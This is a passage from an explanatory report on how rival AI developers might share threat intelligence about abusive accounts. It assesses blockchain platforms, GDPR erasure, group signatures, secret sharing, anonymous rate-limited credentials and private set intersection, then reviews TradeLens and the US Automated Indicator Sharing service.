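Ali and colleagues tested TrustShare in four configurations. With one simulated organisation and two computers, it handled 180 transactions per second with a delay of 90 milliseconds. A cluster that shares work among machines performed best, handling 500 per second with a delay of 75 milliseconds. That is 43 million transactions a day, and each one can point to a file containing many indicators. Speed is unlikely to be what prevents companies from using TrustShare.

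The evaluation also compared TrustShare with a central system. As the load increased, the central system's delay rose from 40 to 310 milliseconds and TrustShare's from 70 to 175. The central system also stopped working when its single coordinator failed. But an ordinary company would run backup servers, so this test doesn't show that a sharing network needs a blockchain. Six AI developers would probably create a light load, and the central system was faster under light loads.

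Ali and colleagues also say that TrustShare is Byzantine fault tolerant, which means that it keeps working correctly even if some of its computers send false messages. This claim matters more for competitors, because rivals who run a ledger together would want protection from false messages as well as crashes. But Ali and colleagues suggest using Raft or Kafka to put transactions in order, and these tolerate only crashes.

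### Unchanged is not the same as true

A hash on a ledger proves that a report hasn't changed since someone recorded it, but not that the report was true. If a contributor invents forty malicious network addresses and publishes them, every recipient will still find that the hashes match.

The hash still helps with accountability, because the contributor can't quietly correct the false addresses later and claim they were always right. But Dunnett and colleagues use "verifiable" to mean only that a recipient can confirm that the parts it receives belong to the original report. Their design doesn't check whether the original was accurate.

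TrustShare scores its members. One member's trust in another combines direct trust, which comes from their past exchanges, with indirect trust, which comes from other members' feedback:

trust = α × direct trust + (1 − α) × indirect trust

The weight α is between 0 and 1. In Ali and colleagues' example, α is 0.7, direct trust is 0.75 and indirect trust is 0.60, so the score is 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.705. Feedback counts for more if it is recent or comes from a trusted member.

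The score rates members, not individual reports, so a contributor could earn a high score with fifty accurate reports and then plant a false one. Direct trust also includes how quickly a member responds, which has little to do with whether its reports are true.

Other designs pay people to check reports. In their survey chapter, Dunnett and colleagues describe DEALER, a marketplace in which three verifiers review each report put up for sale and share a fee. In BLOCIS, contributors pay a deposit and lose it if the system judges their report false. BLOCIS discouraged malicious contributors in a simulation. But if verifiers receive part of the lost deposits, they have a reason to call honest reports false. Verifiers also have to read the reports, so more people see the sensitive parts.

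*A Hybrid PoS–PoW Blockchain Framework for Secure Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing* (May 2026), from Nile University in Egypt, describes CTIB, a system that gives this job to a committee of five validators, three of whom must approve each report. CTIB then requires a short computational puzzle to be solved before it records the report's hash. The puzzle is supposed to make an approved report harder to delay or suppress.

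Each validator can score a report from 0 to 1 on five criteria: correct format, well-formed indicators, relevance, the contributor's credibility, and agreement with other sources. The validator takes a weighted average and approves the report if the result reaches a threshold.

Suppose a contributor submits two reports, one about a real attack that nobody else has noticed and one about an invented attack. Both have the correct format, well-formed indicators and a relevant subject, so they score 1 on the first three criteria. Both get 0.8 for the contributor's credibility and 0 for agreement, because no other source mentions either attack. With equal weights, each report scores 0.76. Changing the weights or the threshold wouldn't separate them, because they score the same on every criterion. Unless its members investigated the attacks themselves, the committee would have to accept both reports,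 including the false one, or reject both, including the new discovery.

The Nile University team hasn't tested whether validators can judge reports well. Its prototype used a preset committee and recorded each vote as yes or no. It processed between 141 and 166 reports a minute, with a typical delay of 326 to 403 milliseconds, but these figures don't include the time an analyst would need to read a report.

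AI developers may do best to verify a report against their own records. If a rival reports forty accounts that write phishing emails, a developer can search its own users for the same payment details before banning anyone. This takes work and can't confirm an attack that has reached only one company, but the developer doesn't have to trust a committee's vote.

### A permanent ledger and the duty to delete

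Threat reports can contain personal data even when they leave out users' conversations. Dunnett and colleagues note in their survey chapter that Germany treats network addresses, which are common threat indicators, as personal information.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased in many circumstances. Suppose a report includes the email address of a student whom an AI developer banned by mistake, and the student asks for the address to be deleted. The operator of an ordinary database can delete it, but the members of a blockchain can't remove it without breaking the chain of hashes or rebuilding the later blocks.

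TrustShare keeps reports off the ledger. Ali and colleagues make the owner of a report responsible for deleting it, and let certificate authorities revoke members' credentials. They say the framework complies with the GDPR, but also call applying the right to erasure across the whole network "impractical and unfeasible". The second statement is more convincing, because revoking a credential may stop a member from using the network but doesn't delete anything. The payment company can delete its own copy of a file from IPFS, but other computers may still have copies.

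When engineers can't delete an encrypted file, they sometimes destroy its key instead. Attribute-based encryption makes this difficult because every member with the right attributes already has a key that opens the file. The payment company can't destroy those keys, and the other members need them for other reports.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, published draft guidelines on blockchain in April 2025. It published the final version, *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), on 7 July 2026. The final version differs very little from the draft, according to *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May.

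The European Data Protection Board advises against putting readable personal data on a blockchain, according to El Derecho's *El Comité Europeo de Protección de Datos aprueba las Directrices* (2026). The board recommends that companies keep such data in their ordinary systems and record on the blockchain only a cryptographic proof that it exists, such as a hash made with a secret key. People keep their rights to access, correct and erase their data, whatever technology a company uses.

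Dunnett and colleagues' nonces work much like a secret key. If the payment company deletes part of a report along with its nonce, outsiders can learn almost nothing from the hash on IPFS. But a recipient that kept the part and the nonce can still connect them to the hash. The company would have to ask every recipient to delete its copy, because a smart contract can't delete those copies.

The EDPB (2026), in its account of the public consultation, rejected the argument that a ledger's permanence overrides the GDPR. It also declined to recognise any particular cryptographic method as fully compliant. It recommends permissioned blockchains because they make it easier to establish who is responsible for the data. This recommendation favours designs like TrustShare.

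The board added that transaction records, wallet addresses and event logs can also be personal data if they help to identify someone. An alias for a company usually wouldn't count, because the GDPR protects people and not companies. But a ledger that shows which analyst uploaded a report could contain personal data, even if the report is stored elsewhere. TrustShare records a user's identity with each upload, so members would need to make sure that this identity is the company's and not an employee's.

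### How much evidence there is

Researchers have proposed many blockchains for sharing threat reports. *Collaborative Cybersecurity Using Blockchain* (Miller and Pahl, 2024) reviews 71 papers from 2016 to 2023 on blockchains that help organisations defend themselves together. Miller and Pahl found a fragmented field with no leading research group, and criticised many recent projects for using an unsuitable method to agree on new blocks.

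*Blockchain and Distributed Ledger Technologies for Cyberthreat Intelligence Sharing* (Tariq, Qayyum and colleagues, 2025) lists 41 works in its tables, about thirty of which propose a blockchain or similar ledger. The tables don't sort the designs by stage of development. The paper describes proofs of concept, simulations, testbeds and cost measurements, but none of the table entries reports a blockchain that real organisations used to exchange their own threat reports.

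Ali and colleagues compare TrustShare with a smaller sample of five earlier systems. Three had a prototype or a testbed, including one prototype for medical data, and two relied mainly on simulation. They describe TrustShare as a full implementation, but they tested it with simulated workloads. Neither comparison includes a design that its developers tested with real organisations sharing real reports.

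Little had changed by 2026. The Nile University team describe most blockchain systems for threat reports as conceptual or limited proofs of concept. They ran CTIB on a local development network and left encryption, digital signature checks and member admission for later work. They say CTIB isn't ready for production.

These tests show that the software can record hashes and control access quickly enough, but not whether companies would contribute sensitive reports or whether verifiers would agree on which reports are true. Ali and colleagues plan field trials of TrustShare with national and industry alliances, which could begin to answer these questions.

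## Anonymous signatures that a quorum can trace

A TRADE registrar can, without a vote, unmask any member it admitted. Group signatures remove this power. The signature on each report contains the contributor's identity, encrypted so that only the holder of an opening key can read it. Several registrars can each hold a piece of that key, so that none of them can read the identity alone. Everyone else can check that a member wrote the report but can't tell which one.

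### How a group signature works

An ordinary digital signature identifies its signer because readers check it with a public key that belongs to one company. *Group Signatures* (Chaum and van Heyst, 1991) introduced a version in which each member of a group signs with a different secret key, but readers check every signature with the same public key.

Giving all the members a copy of one secret key would be an easy way to hide who signed a report. But nobody could then trace a signature or remove a single member, as Gennaro, Goldfeder and Ithurburn explain in *Fully Distributed Group Signatures*, so an abusive developer could go unidentified indefinitely.

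Formal definitions of what a group signature should achieve came in 2003, from Bellare, Micciancio and Warinschi in *Foundations of Group Signatures*. They also built a scheme that meets the definitions. Suppose there are six AI developers in the group and Developer 3 wants to sign its report on the phishing accounts:

1. It signs the report with its own secret key, as it would sign any document.
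2. It encrypts that signature, together with its member number and a certificate of membership, so that only the group's manager can decrypt them.
3. It attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces readers that the encrypted package contains a valid signature and certificate but tells them nothing else about the contents.

A reader who checks the proof learns that some member signed the report, and the manager can identify that member as Developer 3 by decrypting the package.

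Bellare and colleagues describe their scheme as impractical, but later schemes are fast and produce small signatures. Cryptographers have reduced a signature to two points on an elliptic curve and three numbers. Together these take up 192 bytes on the widely used curve BLS12-381, and the phishing report itself would be many times longer.

### Joining, signing and judging

The 2003 definitions assume that the membership never changes and that members trust the manager. Later "dynamic" schemes let companies join at any time and divide the manager's job between an issuer, which admits members, and an opener, which traces signatures. Sakai, Schuldt and colleagues, in *On the Security of Dynamic Group Signatures*, set out the usual model. Leaving out some of the inputs, its main operations are:

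- **Join.** Developer 3 creates a personal key pair and contacts the issuer. It comes away with a secret signing key, gsk₃, and the issuer records its registration.
- **Sign.** The developer computes a signature σ = Sign(gsk₃, m) on its report m.
- **Verify.** Anyone can compute Verify(m, σ) with the group's public key. The result is 1 if the signature is valid and 0 otherwise.
- **Open.** The opener uses its secret key to compute Open(m, σ) = (3, τ), where 3 is the member's number and τ is a proof that the answer is correct.
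- **Judge.** Anyone can compute Judge(3, m, σ, τ), which is 1 if the proof holds up.

TRADE has no equivalent of the last operation, so when a TRADE registrar names a company, the other members have to take the registrar's word that the company held the key. With a group signature, a developer facing expulsion can demand the proof and check it.

### What the mathematics guarantees

Cryptographers define anonymity with a game. An attacker picks a report and two members, such as Developers 3 and 5. A coin toss, b, decides which of them signs the report, and the attacker has to guess the result from the signature. The scheme is anonymous if, for any attacker with realistic computing power,

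|Pr[guess = b] − ½| ≈ 0

where "≈ 0" means that the number becomes vanishingly small as the keys get longer. The game gives the attacker a lot of help. It may have every member's signing key, including those of Developers 3 and 5, and may ask the opener to unmask any signature except the one in question.

This kind of anonymity also prevents readers from linking a member's reports to each other. Bellare and colleagues conclude that anonymity and unlinkability are technically the same property. Readers therefore can't collect clues about a member across its reports, as they could if it used an alias, but they also can't see its track record.

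The signature proves that one of the six developers wrote the phishing report, so no signature scheme can stop the other five from identifying the author by telling each other that they didn't write it.

Traceability means that dishonest members can't produce a valid signature that escapes the opener, even by pooling their keys:

Pr[Verify(m, σ) = 1, but Open names nobody or Judge rejects its proof] ≈ 0

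Non-frameability protects an honest member, i, from the authorities:

Pr[Verify(m, σ) = 1 and Judge(i, m, σ, τ) = 1, but member i never signed m] ≈ 0

Even if the issuer and the opener conspire, they can't sign for Developer 3, because the developer completed its signing key on its own computers and never sent it to them.

So anonymity and accountability can coexist, provided that the anonymity is only against people who don't have the opening key.

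The standard definitions also have gaps. Sakai and colleagues noticed that non-frameability stops people from blaming an innocent member, but doesn't stop a member from claiming a signature that isn't its own. In Jens Groth's scheme, the most efficient dynamic scheme at the time, a member could forge a proof that it had written somebody else's report. One developer could take credit for a rival's discovery. A developer whose false report had caused harm could also persuade another to take the blame, which Sakai and colleagues call "proxy confession". They fixed this with a fairly simple change to Groth's scheme.

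More recently, Krenn, Samelin and Slamanig (2025), in *Foundations of Dynamic Group Signatures*, constructed a scheme that satisfies definitions like the standard ones but lets the opener produce valid signatures that belong to no admitted member, even when the issuer is honest. A dishonest opener could use such a flaw to publish false reports that nobody would have to answer for. Krenn and colleagues designed the scheme to show that such definitions allow the flaw, so other schemes don't necessarily have it. They also define extra properties that rule it out and give a scheme that has them.

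### Splitting the opening key

The registrars can split the opening key so that several of them have to cooperate to use it.

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock up their documents so that any six can open the cabinet but no five can. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks and each scientist would need 252 keys. Shamir's solution uses the fact that two points determine a straight line, three points determine a parabola, and so on.

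Suppose that any two of three registrars should be able to recover an opening key, and that the key is the number 9. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by the prime number 13, so 14 becomes 1 and −4 becomes 9. Someone picks a random slope, say 5, and draws the line

f(x) = 9 + 5x

The key is the value of the line at x = 0, and each registrar gets the value at another point:

| Registrar | Calculation | Piece |
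|---|---|---|
| A | 9 + 5 × 1 = 14 | 1 |
| B | 9 + 5 × 2 = 19 | 6 |
| C | 9 + 5 × 3 = 24 | 11 |

If A and B cooperate, they find that the line rises by 5 between their points. They go back one step from A's piece to get the key, 1 − 5 = −4, which is 9 modulo 13. A's and C's pieces differ by 10 over two steps, so A and C find the same slope and key.

Registrar A learns nothing about the key from its own piece. A key of 0 with a slope of 1 would give A the piece 1, and so would a key of 4 with a slope of 10, because 4 + 10 = 14, which is 1 modulo 13. Each of the 13 possible keys fits exactly one slope, and all the slopes were equally likely, so no amount of computing power would help A narrow down the key. Real keys are far longer, because anyone could try 13 possibilities by hand.

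The registrars should avoid rebuilding the key, since anyone who sees it can open every other signature too. *Who let the DOGS out* (Dehez-Clementi, Deneuville and colleagues, 2020) describes a group signature scheme that records its operations on a blockchain. To trace one message, members reconstruct the opening key and publish it on a ledger that anyone can read, which would expose the author of every message signed under that key. A sharing network could reduce the number of people exposed by changing the key every week, but one dispute would still identify everyone who contributed that week.

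Threshold decryption avoids the problem. In the example, the key equals twice A's piece minus B's piece: 2 × 1 − 6 = −4, or 9. A and B can each apply their own piece to the encrypted name in one signature, then combine the two results in the same proportions to decrypt the name. The pieces never leave the registrars' computers.

Someone also has to create the pieces, and in Shamir's scheme that person knows the key. Dehez-Clementi and colleagues use distributed key generation instead. Each participant picks a secret number and sends the others pieces of it, and the key is the sum of these numbers. Each participant adds up the pieces they receive to get a piece of the key, and nobody ever knows the whole key.

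Gennaro and colleagues also split the issuer's job. Otherwise, a dishonest issuer could admit a fake company and use its key to sign reports that trace to no real company. The researchers say splitting the issuer was much harder than splitting the opener, which others had already done.

### Too many conspirators or too few volunteers

Suppose there are seven registrars, and five of them must cooperate to open a signature. If five conspire, they can unmask every contributor, including those who signed reports years ago. They can do this on their own computers without leaving a record, so a blockchain would record only the openings they chose to put to a vote. They still couldn't frame an honest developer, because that would require the developer's signing key.

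On the other hand, three registrars can block every opening by refusing to help or by losing their pieces. With a threshold of four, four registrars would be needed either to conspire or to block an opening. If all seven had to agree, a single lost piece would make every contributor permanently untraceable. Shamir points out that such a veto can paralyse a group, and that its members can choose the numbers according to how much they fear each danger.

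The members should also consider who serves as registrars. If the six developers filled that role with a threshold of four, any four could secretly unmask their other two rivals. Outside registrars would have less interest in doing so, but might be slower to respond.

Registrars can replace their pieces without changing the key. In the example, they could switch to a slope of 2, giving A, B and C the new pieces 11, 0 and 2. A thief who stole A's old piece last year and B's new piece today would calculate 2 × 1 − 0 = 2, which is the wrong key. Replacing the pieces protects the key only if the registrars destroy their old ones.

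Some schemes restrict the opener further by requiring a code from a separate authority for each message whose signature it opens. In a network, this authority could be an arbitrator who releases the code only after deciding that a report broke the rules. The registrars then couldn't trace old signatures at will unless the arbitrator colluded with them.

If a developer published one false report, the others would probably want to recheck its earlier ones. With a basic group signature, the registrars would have to open every report on the network to find them, which would reveal who wrote each one. Gennaro and colleagues mention a variant called traceable signatures, which lets an authority identify all of one member's signatures and leave the rest anonymous.

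### Limits and expulsion without a name

An anonymous member could flood the network with reports. *How to Win the Clone Wars* (Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues, 2006) addresses this by giving each member a dispenser of n electronic tokens. A member uses one token each time it proves its membership, and the dispenser refills automatically at the start of each period.

*Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) describes a newer system called ARC. A server could use it to accept three reports a month from each developer. With each report, the developer's software would pick a number from 0 to 2 and combine it with a secret and the name of the month to produce a tag. It would also prove in zero knowledge that it had followed these rules. The developer would have only three possible tags for November, so a fourth report would repeat one. The server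 would see the repetition and reject the report, without learning which developer had sent it. In December the developer would get three new tags.

The messages are short. On P-256, a standard elliptic curve, a developer would send 226 bytes to request a credential and receive 454 bytes in reply.

The same method could show whether three unsigned reports about a phishing group come from three companies or one. The server could replace the month with the name of the phishing group and set the limit to one. Each developer would then have only one tag for that group, so three different tags would mean three members had confirmed the report. In ARC only the server can check the tags, so readers would have to trust its count.

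Tags limit the number of reports but provide no way to punish a member for a bad one. Schlesinger's *Anonymous Credit Tokens Privacy Pass Integration* presents tokens that the issuer can revoke by refusing a refund. A sharing network could require a developer to spend its token when it submits a report, and issue a replacement once readers had checked the report. If the report was false, the developer would get no replacement and could submit nothing more, and the server wouldn't need to know the developer's name. The network would still have to limit each company to, for example, one token a year, or the developer could ask for another. Honest members would also have to wait for a check before they could report again, which could be a serious drawback during a fast-moving attack.

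Removing a member from a group signature scheme is more complicated. Bootle, Cerulli and colleagues (2016), in *Foundations of Fully Dynamic Group Signatures*, define schemes for groups whose members can leave as well as join. One difficulty is how to treat a former member's old signatures. If they become invalid when Developer 4 leaves, anyone who rechecks the old reports can see which ones Developer 4 wrote. If they remain valid, members need new signing keys from time to time, so that the issuer can withhold one from Developer 4.

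Alternatively, the issuer can publish one number, called an accumulator, that represents all the valid credentials. Each member proves in zero knowledge that its credential is among them, and the issuer excludes a credential by publishing a new number. To have an offender's credential removed, the opener could give the issuer its serial number without announcing the company's name, although the issuer might be able to look the name up. Members have to keep track of every change to the accumulator.

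### Signatures that outlast their secrecy

The security of most efficient group signatures depends on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. Someone who saves the signatures today could use such a computer years later to read the encrypted names.

The same worry led a working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, to abandon ARC on 22 July 2026. The group had adopted a companion document, *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood, 2026), but had been unable to develop an attractive version of ARC that would keep users unlinkable against quantum computers. Patton (2026), in *Late binding with PQ privacy*, says that such computers could arrive as early as 2029. He notes that some older types of anonymous token would fare better, because an attacker with a quantum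 computer could forge new tokens but couldn't link those already issued to the people who received them.

This is a good reason not to store group signatures on a blockchain. An ordinary server could delete them after two years, when nobody is likely to need a trace. Some readers might have kept copies, but every computer that maintains a blockchain would have one. Some group signatures should resist quantum computers, but Gennaro and colleagues described splitting the manager's job in such a scheme as an open problem.

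### Idemix and its restrictions

Hyperledger Fabric, the blockchain software behind TRADE and TrustShare, already supports a form of anonymous credential through Identity Mixer, or Idemix. Hyperledger Fabric's *MSP Implementation with Identity Mixer* explains how an issuer certifies facts about a user in a credential. The user can then prove some of those facts in zero knowledge and keep the rest hidden. The user can make any number of proofs from one credential, and not even the issuer can tell that two proofs came from the same user.

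This would be a big improvement on TRADE's badges. The bank that might have needed 6,240 badges a year could use one credential, renewed when its profile changed, and it wouldn't have to reveal to the identity blockchain which temporary key it was using.

Unfortunately, Fabric's version can't do this yet. Its documentation lists several restrictions:

- A credential contains exactly four attributes: the user's organisational unit, its role, an enrolment number and a number reserved for revocation. Fabric always reveals the first two and hides the others from readers. A policy like "a bank that has contributed three reports" would need custom attributes, which Fabric doesn't support.
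- The issuer can't revoke a credential.
- Each transaction reveals which organisation issued the signer's credential. If every AI developer issued its own, readers would see at once which developer had sent a report, and only the employee would be anonymous.
- Organisations that use Idemix can't approve transactions or new smart contracts. In a network with two ordinary organisations and two Idemix ones, the default rules require three approvals for a new contract, but only two organisations can give one.

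The documentation recommends only one Idemix issuer on each ledger. All six developers could get their credentials from it, and would then be anonymous among themselves as long as it put them in the same organisational unit. But a single organisation would then control admission again. The enrolment number might eventually help an auditor trace a user, but the documentation leaves auditing for future releases, so Idemix in Fabric provides anonymity without accountability.

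*Anonymous Transactions with Revocation and Auditing in Hyperledger Fabric* (Bogatov, De Caro and colleagues, 2019) proposes a way to add these features, which the standard software lacks. A network that needed them would have to build on research like this.

### Comparing lists of banned accounts

Sometimes a developer only wants to know whether any of the accounts it has banned are also on a rival's list, and doesn't need the rival's report. Private set intersection lets two companies find the accounts they have in common without showing each other the rest.

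If companies exchanged plain hashes of the email addresses, a rival could hash its guesses and look for matches. Private set intersection prevents this by adding a secret from each company.

In a toy example, Developer A has banned three accounts and Developer B has banned two. Both use the same public formula to turn each account's email address into a number. A's secret is 3 and B's is 5. Each developer raises its numbers to the power of its secret and keeps the remainder after dividing by 47. They then exchange the results, and each repeats the calculation on the other's list using its own secret.

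| Step | Developer A's list | Developer B's list |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts as numbers | 6, 11, 20 | 11, 30 |
| After the owner applies its secret | 28, 15, 10 | 29, 13 |
| After the other developer applies its secret | 2, 43, 31 | 43, 35 |

The number 43 appears in both final lists. Raising a number to the power of 3 and then 5 gives the same result as doing it in the opposite order, so an account that both developers banned ends up as the same number. Each developer returns the other's list in its original order. A sees that 43 is second on its list, and B sees that it is first on its own, so both know that the match is account 11. A doesn't learn about account 30, and B doesn't learn about 6 or 20, but they do learn how long each other's lists are.

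With numbers this small, either developer could work out the other's secret by trying every possibility, so real systems use elliptic curves or very large primes. On a modern curve, a single processor core can do about 20,000 of the necessary calculations a second. If each list had 100,000 accounts, each developer would need about ten seconds to do 200,000 calculations, and the two would exchange around 13 megabytes in total.

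The method finds only exact matches, so it will miss a banned group that opens a new email account. Matching on payment details may work better. The method also doesn't check that developers enter honest lists. Developer B could enter its entire customer list and learn which of its customers A had banned. To prevent this, A could refuse to compare lists above a certain length, or the two could agree in a contract to enter only banned accounts. The developers also know each other's identities, so the method protects the people in the data but doesn't hide who contributed it.

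### What a blockchain would add

None of these methods needs a blockchain, except that Fabric's version of Idemix is part of blockchain software:

| Tool | What it runs on |
|---|---|
| Group signatures | Members' own computers, plus servers for the issuer and the opener |
| Threshold opening | One server for each registrar |
| Rate limits | A server that remembers which tags members have used |
| Idemix credentials | Fabric in the version above, though the same cryptography works elsewhere |
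| Private set intersection | One computer at each company |

An ordinary server could store the signed reports. It couldn't forge a member's signature, but it could delete a report or refuse to publish it. Members would still have to hide their network addresses from the server, as they would with TRADE, and clues in a report's text could still identify the member who wrote it.

A shared ledger would help if the members didn't trust one server to store the tags or the reports. It could also stop a dishonest issuer from identifying Developer 3 by giving it a different group public key from everyone else. That key would put Developer 3 in a group of one, and its signatures would identify it because they would be valid only under that key. If the key were on a ledger that all the members could read, they would notice the difference. But six developers could get the same protection by comparing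 hashes of their keys over the phone.

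## Shared systems in use: TradeLens and the US Automated Indicator Sharing service

Researchers have not reported testing a blockchain for threat reports among real competitors, so the best evidence on whether rivals would share comes from other systems. TradeLens was a blockchain for shipping records that IBM and the shipping company Maersk announced in 2018 and decided to close in 2022. Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) is the US government's free exchange for threat indicators. It has no blockchain, but it hides contributors' names from other members.

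### A ledger that belonged to a competitor

More than 40 organisations can share documents about a single shipment, and they often do it by fax, email and incompatible software. Jovanovic, Kostić and colleagues note in *Managing a blockchain-based platform ecosystem for industry-wide adoption* (2022) that this paperwork can cost more than moving the goods. TradeLens gave carriers, ports, customs offices and their customers one place to record events, such as a container entering a terminal. It also held documents such as the bill of lading, which states the type, quantity and destination of the goods.

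IBM built TradeLens on Hyperledger Fabric, the software it later used for TRADE, and Allouche and colleagues compare their own system with TradeLens, among others. IBM said that each member owned its data and that only that member could grant access to it. Rival carriers could also help run the network as "trust anchors". The Paypers' *Hapag-Lloyd and ONE join Maersk/IBM blockchain platform TradeLens* (2019) explains that each trust anchor would operate a computer on the network, store data and validate transactions.

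Rival carriers were more worried about who owned the business. Hackett (2018) reported that Maersk, the world's largest container carrier, would own 51% of the planned company and IBM 49%. CoinDesk's *IBM and Maersk Struggle to Sign Partners to Shipping Blockchain* reported that a group of large carriers asked at a conference that April who would own the intellectual property, and learned that Maersk and IBM would. The heads of two competitors, CMA CGM and Hapag-Lloyd, publicly dismissed the system as unusable.

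Ten months after the announcement, only one carrier besides Maersk had joined TradeLens, and it ranked 17th in the world by cargo volume. Marvin Erdly, who led TradeLens at IBM, told CoinDesk that the other carriers were essential: "Without that network, we don't have a product." IBM and Maersk replaced the joint venture with a "joint collaboration" and planned an industry advisory board, but kept the intellectual property.

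The large carriers then changed their minds, and by July 2019 CMA CGM, MSC, Ocean Network Express and Hapag-Lloyd had all agreed to join. Hapag-Lloyd (2019) said this would extend TradeLens to more than half of the world's ocean container cargo. An IBM vice president told CoinDesk (2019) that TradeLens's ownership had "not changed at all". In PierNext's *The closure of TradeLens*, Andrés Garrido, who runs a blockchain logistics company, says the carriers joined because Maersk had changed the incentives and the governance to give other shipping lines more transparency.

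So competitors will sometimes join a system that a rival partly owns, if they get a role in running it. The blockchain may have helped by giving them computers to operate and entries to check. But the owners were also working on governance, data privacy and common standards, so it's hard to tell how much of the change the blockchain caused.

Joining was also slow. CMA CGM and MSC took more than a year to connect their systems, and ran a pilot with 15 customers and 6,000 containers. When they finished, IBM's *CMA CGM and MSC Complete TradeLens Integration and Join as Foundation Carriers* (2020) put the membership at more than 175 organisations, including over ten ocean carriers. By then, TradeLens had tracked 30 million container shipments and 1.5 billion events.

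### Why TradeLens closed

In November 2022 Maersk announced that it and IBM would shut down TradeLens by the end of March 2023. Maersk said the two companies had built a viable platform but hadn't achieved "full global industry collaboration", and TradeLens wasn't making enough money to continue as an independent business.

In this account, the owner blames everyone else. Interviews from before the closure suggest that many members had too little to gain. Jovanovic and colleagues conducted 24 interviews between 2018 and 2021, mostly with people in the shipping industry. A terminal operator liked having one connection to TradeLens instead of separate connections to 15 shippers. Customs offices could get earlier and more accurate data for choosing which containers to inspect, and carriers hoped to move fewer empty containers. An IBM consultant said the benefits were hard to communicate because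 they differed so much between members. Some benefits also depended on applications that nobody had written yet.

Garrido says TradeLens never won over shippers and freight forwarders, even after the big carriers had joined. For *Exploring the failure factors of blockchain adopting projects*, Najati interviewed 12 people after TradeLens closed. One expert said companies were reluctant to give their data to a for-profit business and didn't expect enough value in return. Others complained that TradeLens was too complex, connected poorly with existing software and had no way of sharing revenue. Najati recruited the interviewees through LinkedIn, and several were consultants or academics, so their answers are weaker evidence than the carriers' own records would be.

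Hanisch, Goldsby and colleagues (2025), in *Governing Within Semirigid Limits*, studied a large blockchain logistics platform that also closed, though their abstract doesn't name it. They found that its sponsors' central control conflicted with its decentralised design, and that the resulting disputes over ownership, trust and growth repeatedly shifted the platform between centralisation and decentralisation.

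Carriers had already cooperated without a blockchain through INTTRA, a container-booking platform that they set up almost 20 years earlier and owned jointly and equally. It had 60 carriers in 2018, according to CoinDesk. INTTRA did a simpler job than TradeLens and had much longer to grow, but its example suggests that the carriers cared more about who owned a platform than about how it stored records.

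### How AIS hides a contributor

The Department of Homeland Security set up AIS in 2016, under a law that Congress had passed the previous year, and its cybersecurity agency, CISA, now runs the service. A company that wants to join signs the terms of use and connects a server to its security equipment. Suppose a bank finds a website that steals passwords:

1. The bank's software puts the website's address into the STIX format and sends it to CISA.
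2. CISA's software checks the record for personal information and refers anything doubtful to a human reviewer.
3. CISA removes the bank's identity and publishes the record, which other members' software can collect automatically.

CISA knows which bank sent the record, but the other members don't. Even other federal agencies can't learn the bank's name without its consent, according to a 2025 audit by the DHS inspector general, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing*. If the address turns out to belong to a legitimate shop, CISA can ask the bank about it.

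This keeps the bank anonymous to other members but accountable to CISA, much as TRADE's registrars were meant to do. The bank has to trust one organisation to keep its name secret, but it doesn't need a badge, a temporary key or a ledger.

CISA has since moved towards aliases, and it gives each indicator an opinion score so that members can filter out those that seem unreliable.

### The fall after 2020

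DHS OIG's figures show AIS growing for four years and then shrinking quickly:

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 104 | not given |
| 2017 | 188 | 1,732,389 |
| 2018 | 252 | 4,407,831 |
| 2019 | 268 | 4,584,463 |
| 2020 | 304 | 12,041,366 |
| 2021 | 150 | 9,888,099 |
| 2022 | 135 | 809,844 |
| 2023 | 88 | 1,052,596 |
| 2024 | 105 | 10,281,582 |

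From 2020 to 2022, AIS lost more than half its participants and the number of indicators dropped by 93%. The inspector general's 2024 audit examined this decline, and The Record reported two of the causes the auditors gave. CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping organisations that supply data, and a key federal agency had stopped sharing because of unspecified security concerns.

Participation and volume fell at different times. Half the participants left between 2020 and 2021, but the number of indicators fell by only 18%, so most of the organisations that left had probably been reading much more than they contributed. The next year AIS lost 15 more participants, but the number of indicators fell by 92%. Nearly all of that drop came from the one federal agency, which had been supplying about 9 million indicators.

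The recovery in 2024 also depended on one member, a private cybersecurity platform that joined that March and passed on indicators from its own customers. It supplied 89% of the records in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in a separate collection for federal agencies.

The total for 2024 also probably counts the platform's records more than once, because it adds these collections together and the platform contributed about 4.4 million records to each. Without the platform, the total would have been about 1.5 million, slightly more than in 2023.

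In May 2026, the Congressional Research Service, which advises US lawmakers, still described AIS as sharing mainly indicators from government agencies (*The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*). This description may reflect the years before 2022, since it doesn't fit the figures for 2024.

### Why organisations stopped using it

Complaints about quality began while AIS was still growing. DHS OIG (2022) found that CISA had added participants in 2019 and 2020 but had made limited progress improving the information they received. Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system* quotes the auditors' conclusion that the quality of this information was "not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats". Poor quality may explain why so many members left soon afterwards, although the auditors didn't trace individual departures to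 it.

CISA officials told the auditors that members minded the volume of indicators less than the difficulty of sorting them. A hospital, for example, might want only the indicators that concern hospitals, and its security equipment might have room for only some of them. If the indicators aren't labelled by sector, the hospital may ignore the feed. Many security products also couldn't handle the latest version of STIX.

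Some federal agencies were also reluctant to contribute because they didn't want to spend staff time preparing their findings for outsiders, or thought they had nothing new to offer. Others would share with fellow agencies but not with the public collection. Hiding the contributor's name wouldn't solve their concern, which is mainly about who reads the information.

Members also had alternatives to AIS. The Treasury launched its own feed for financial companies in May 2024, with data chosen for their needs. IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) notes that neither the Treasury nor the Office of the Director of National Intelligence used AIS to receive indicators in 2023 or 2024.

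DHS OIG asked 135 participants for their opinions of AIS, and the ten that replied, all private organisations, found it useful. Satisfied members may have been more likely to reply. AIS costs about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 a year for each of the 105 participants in 2024.

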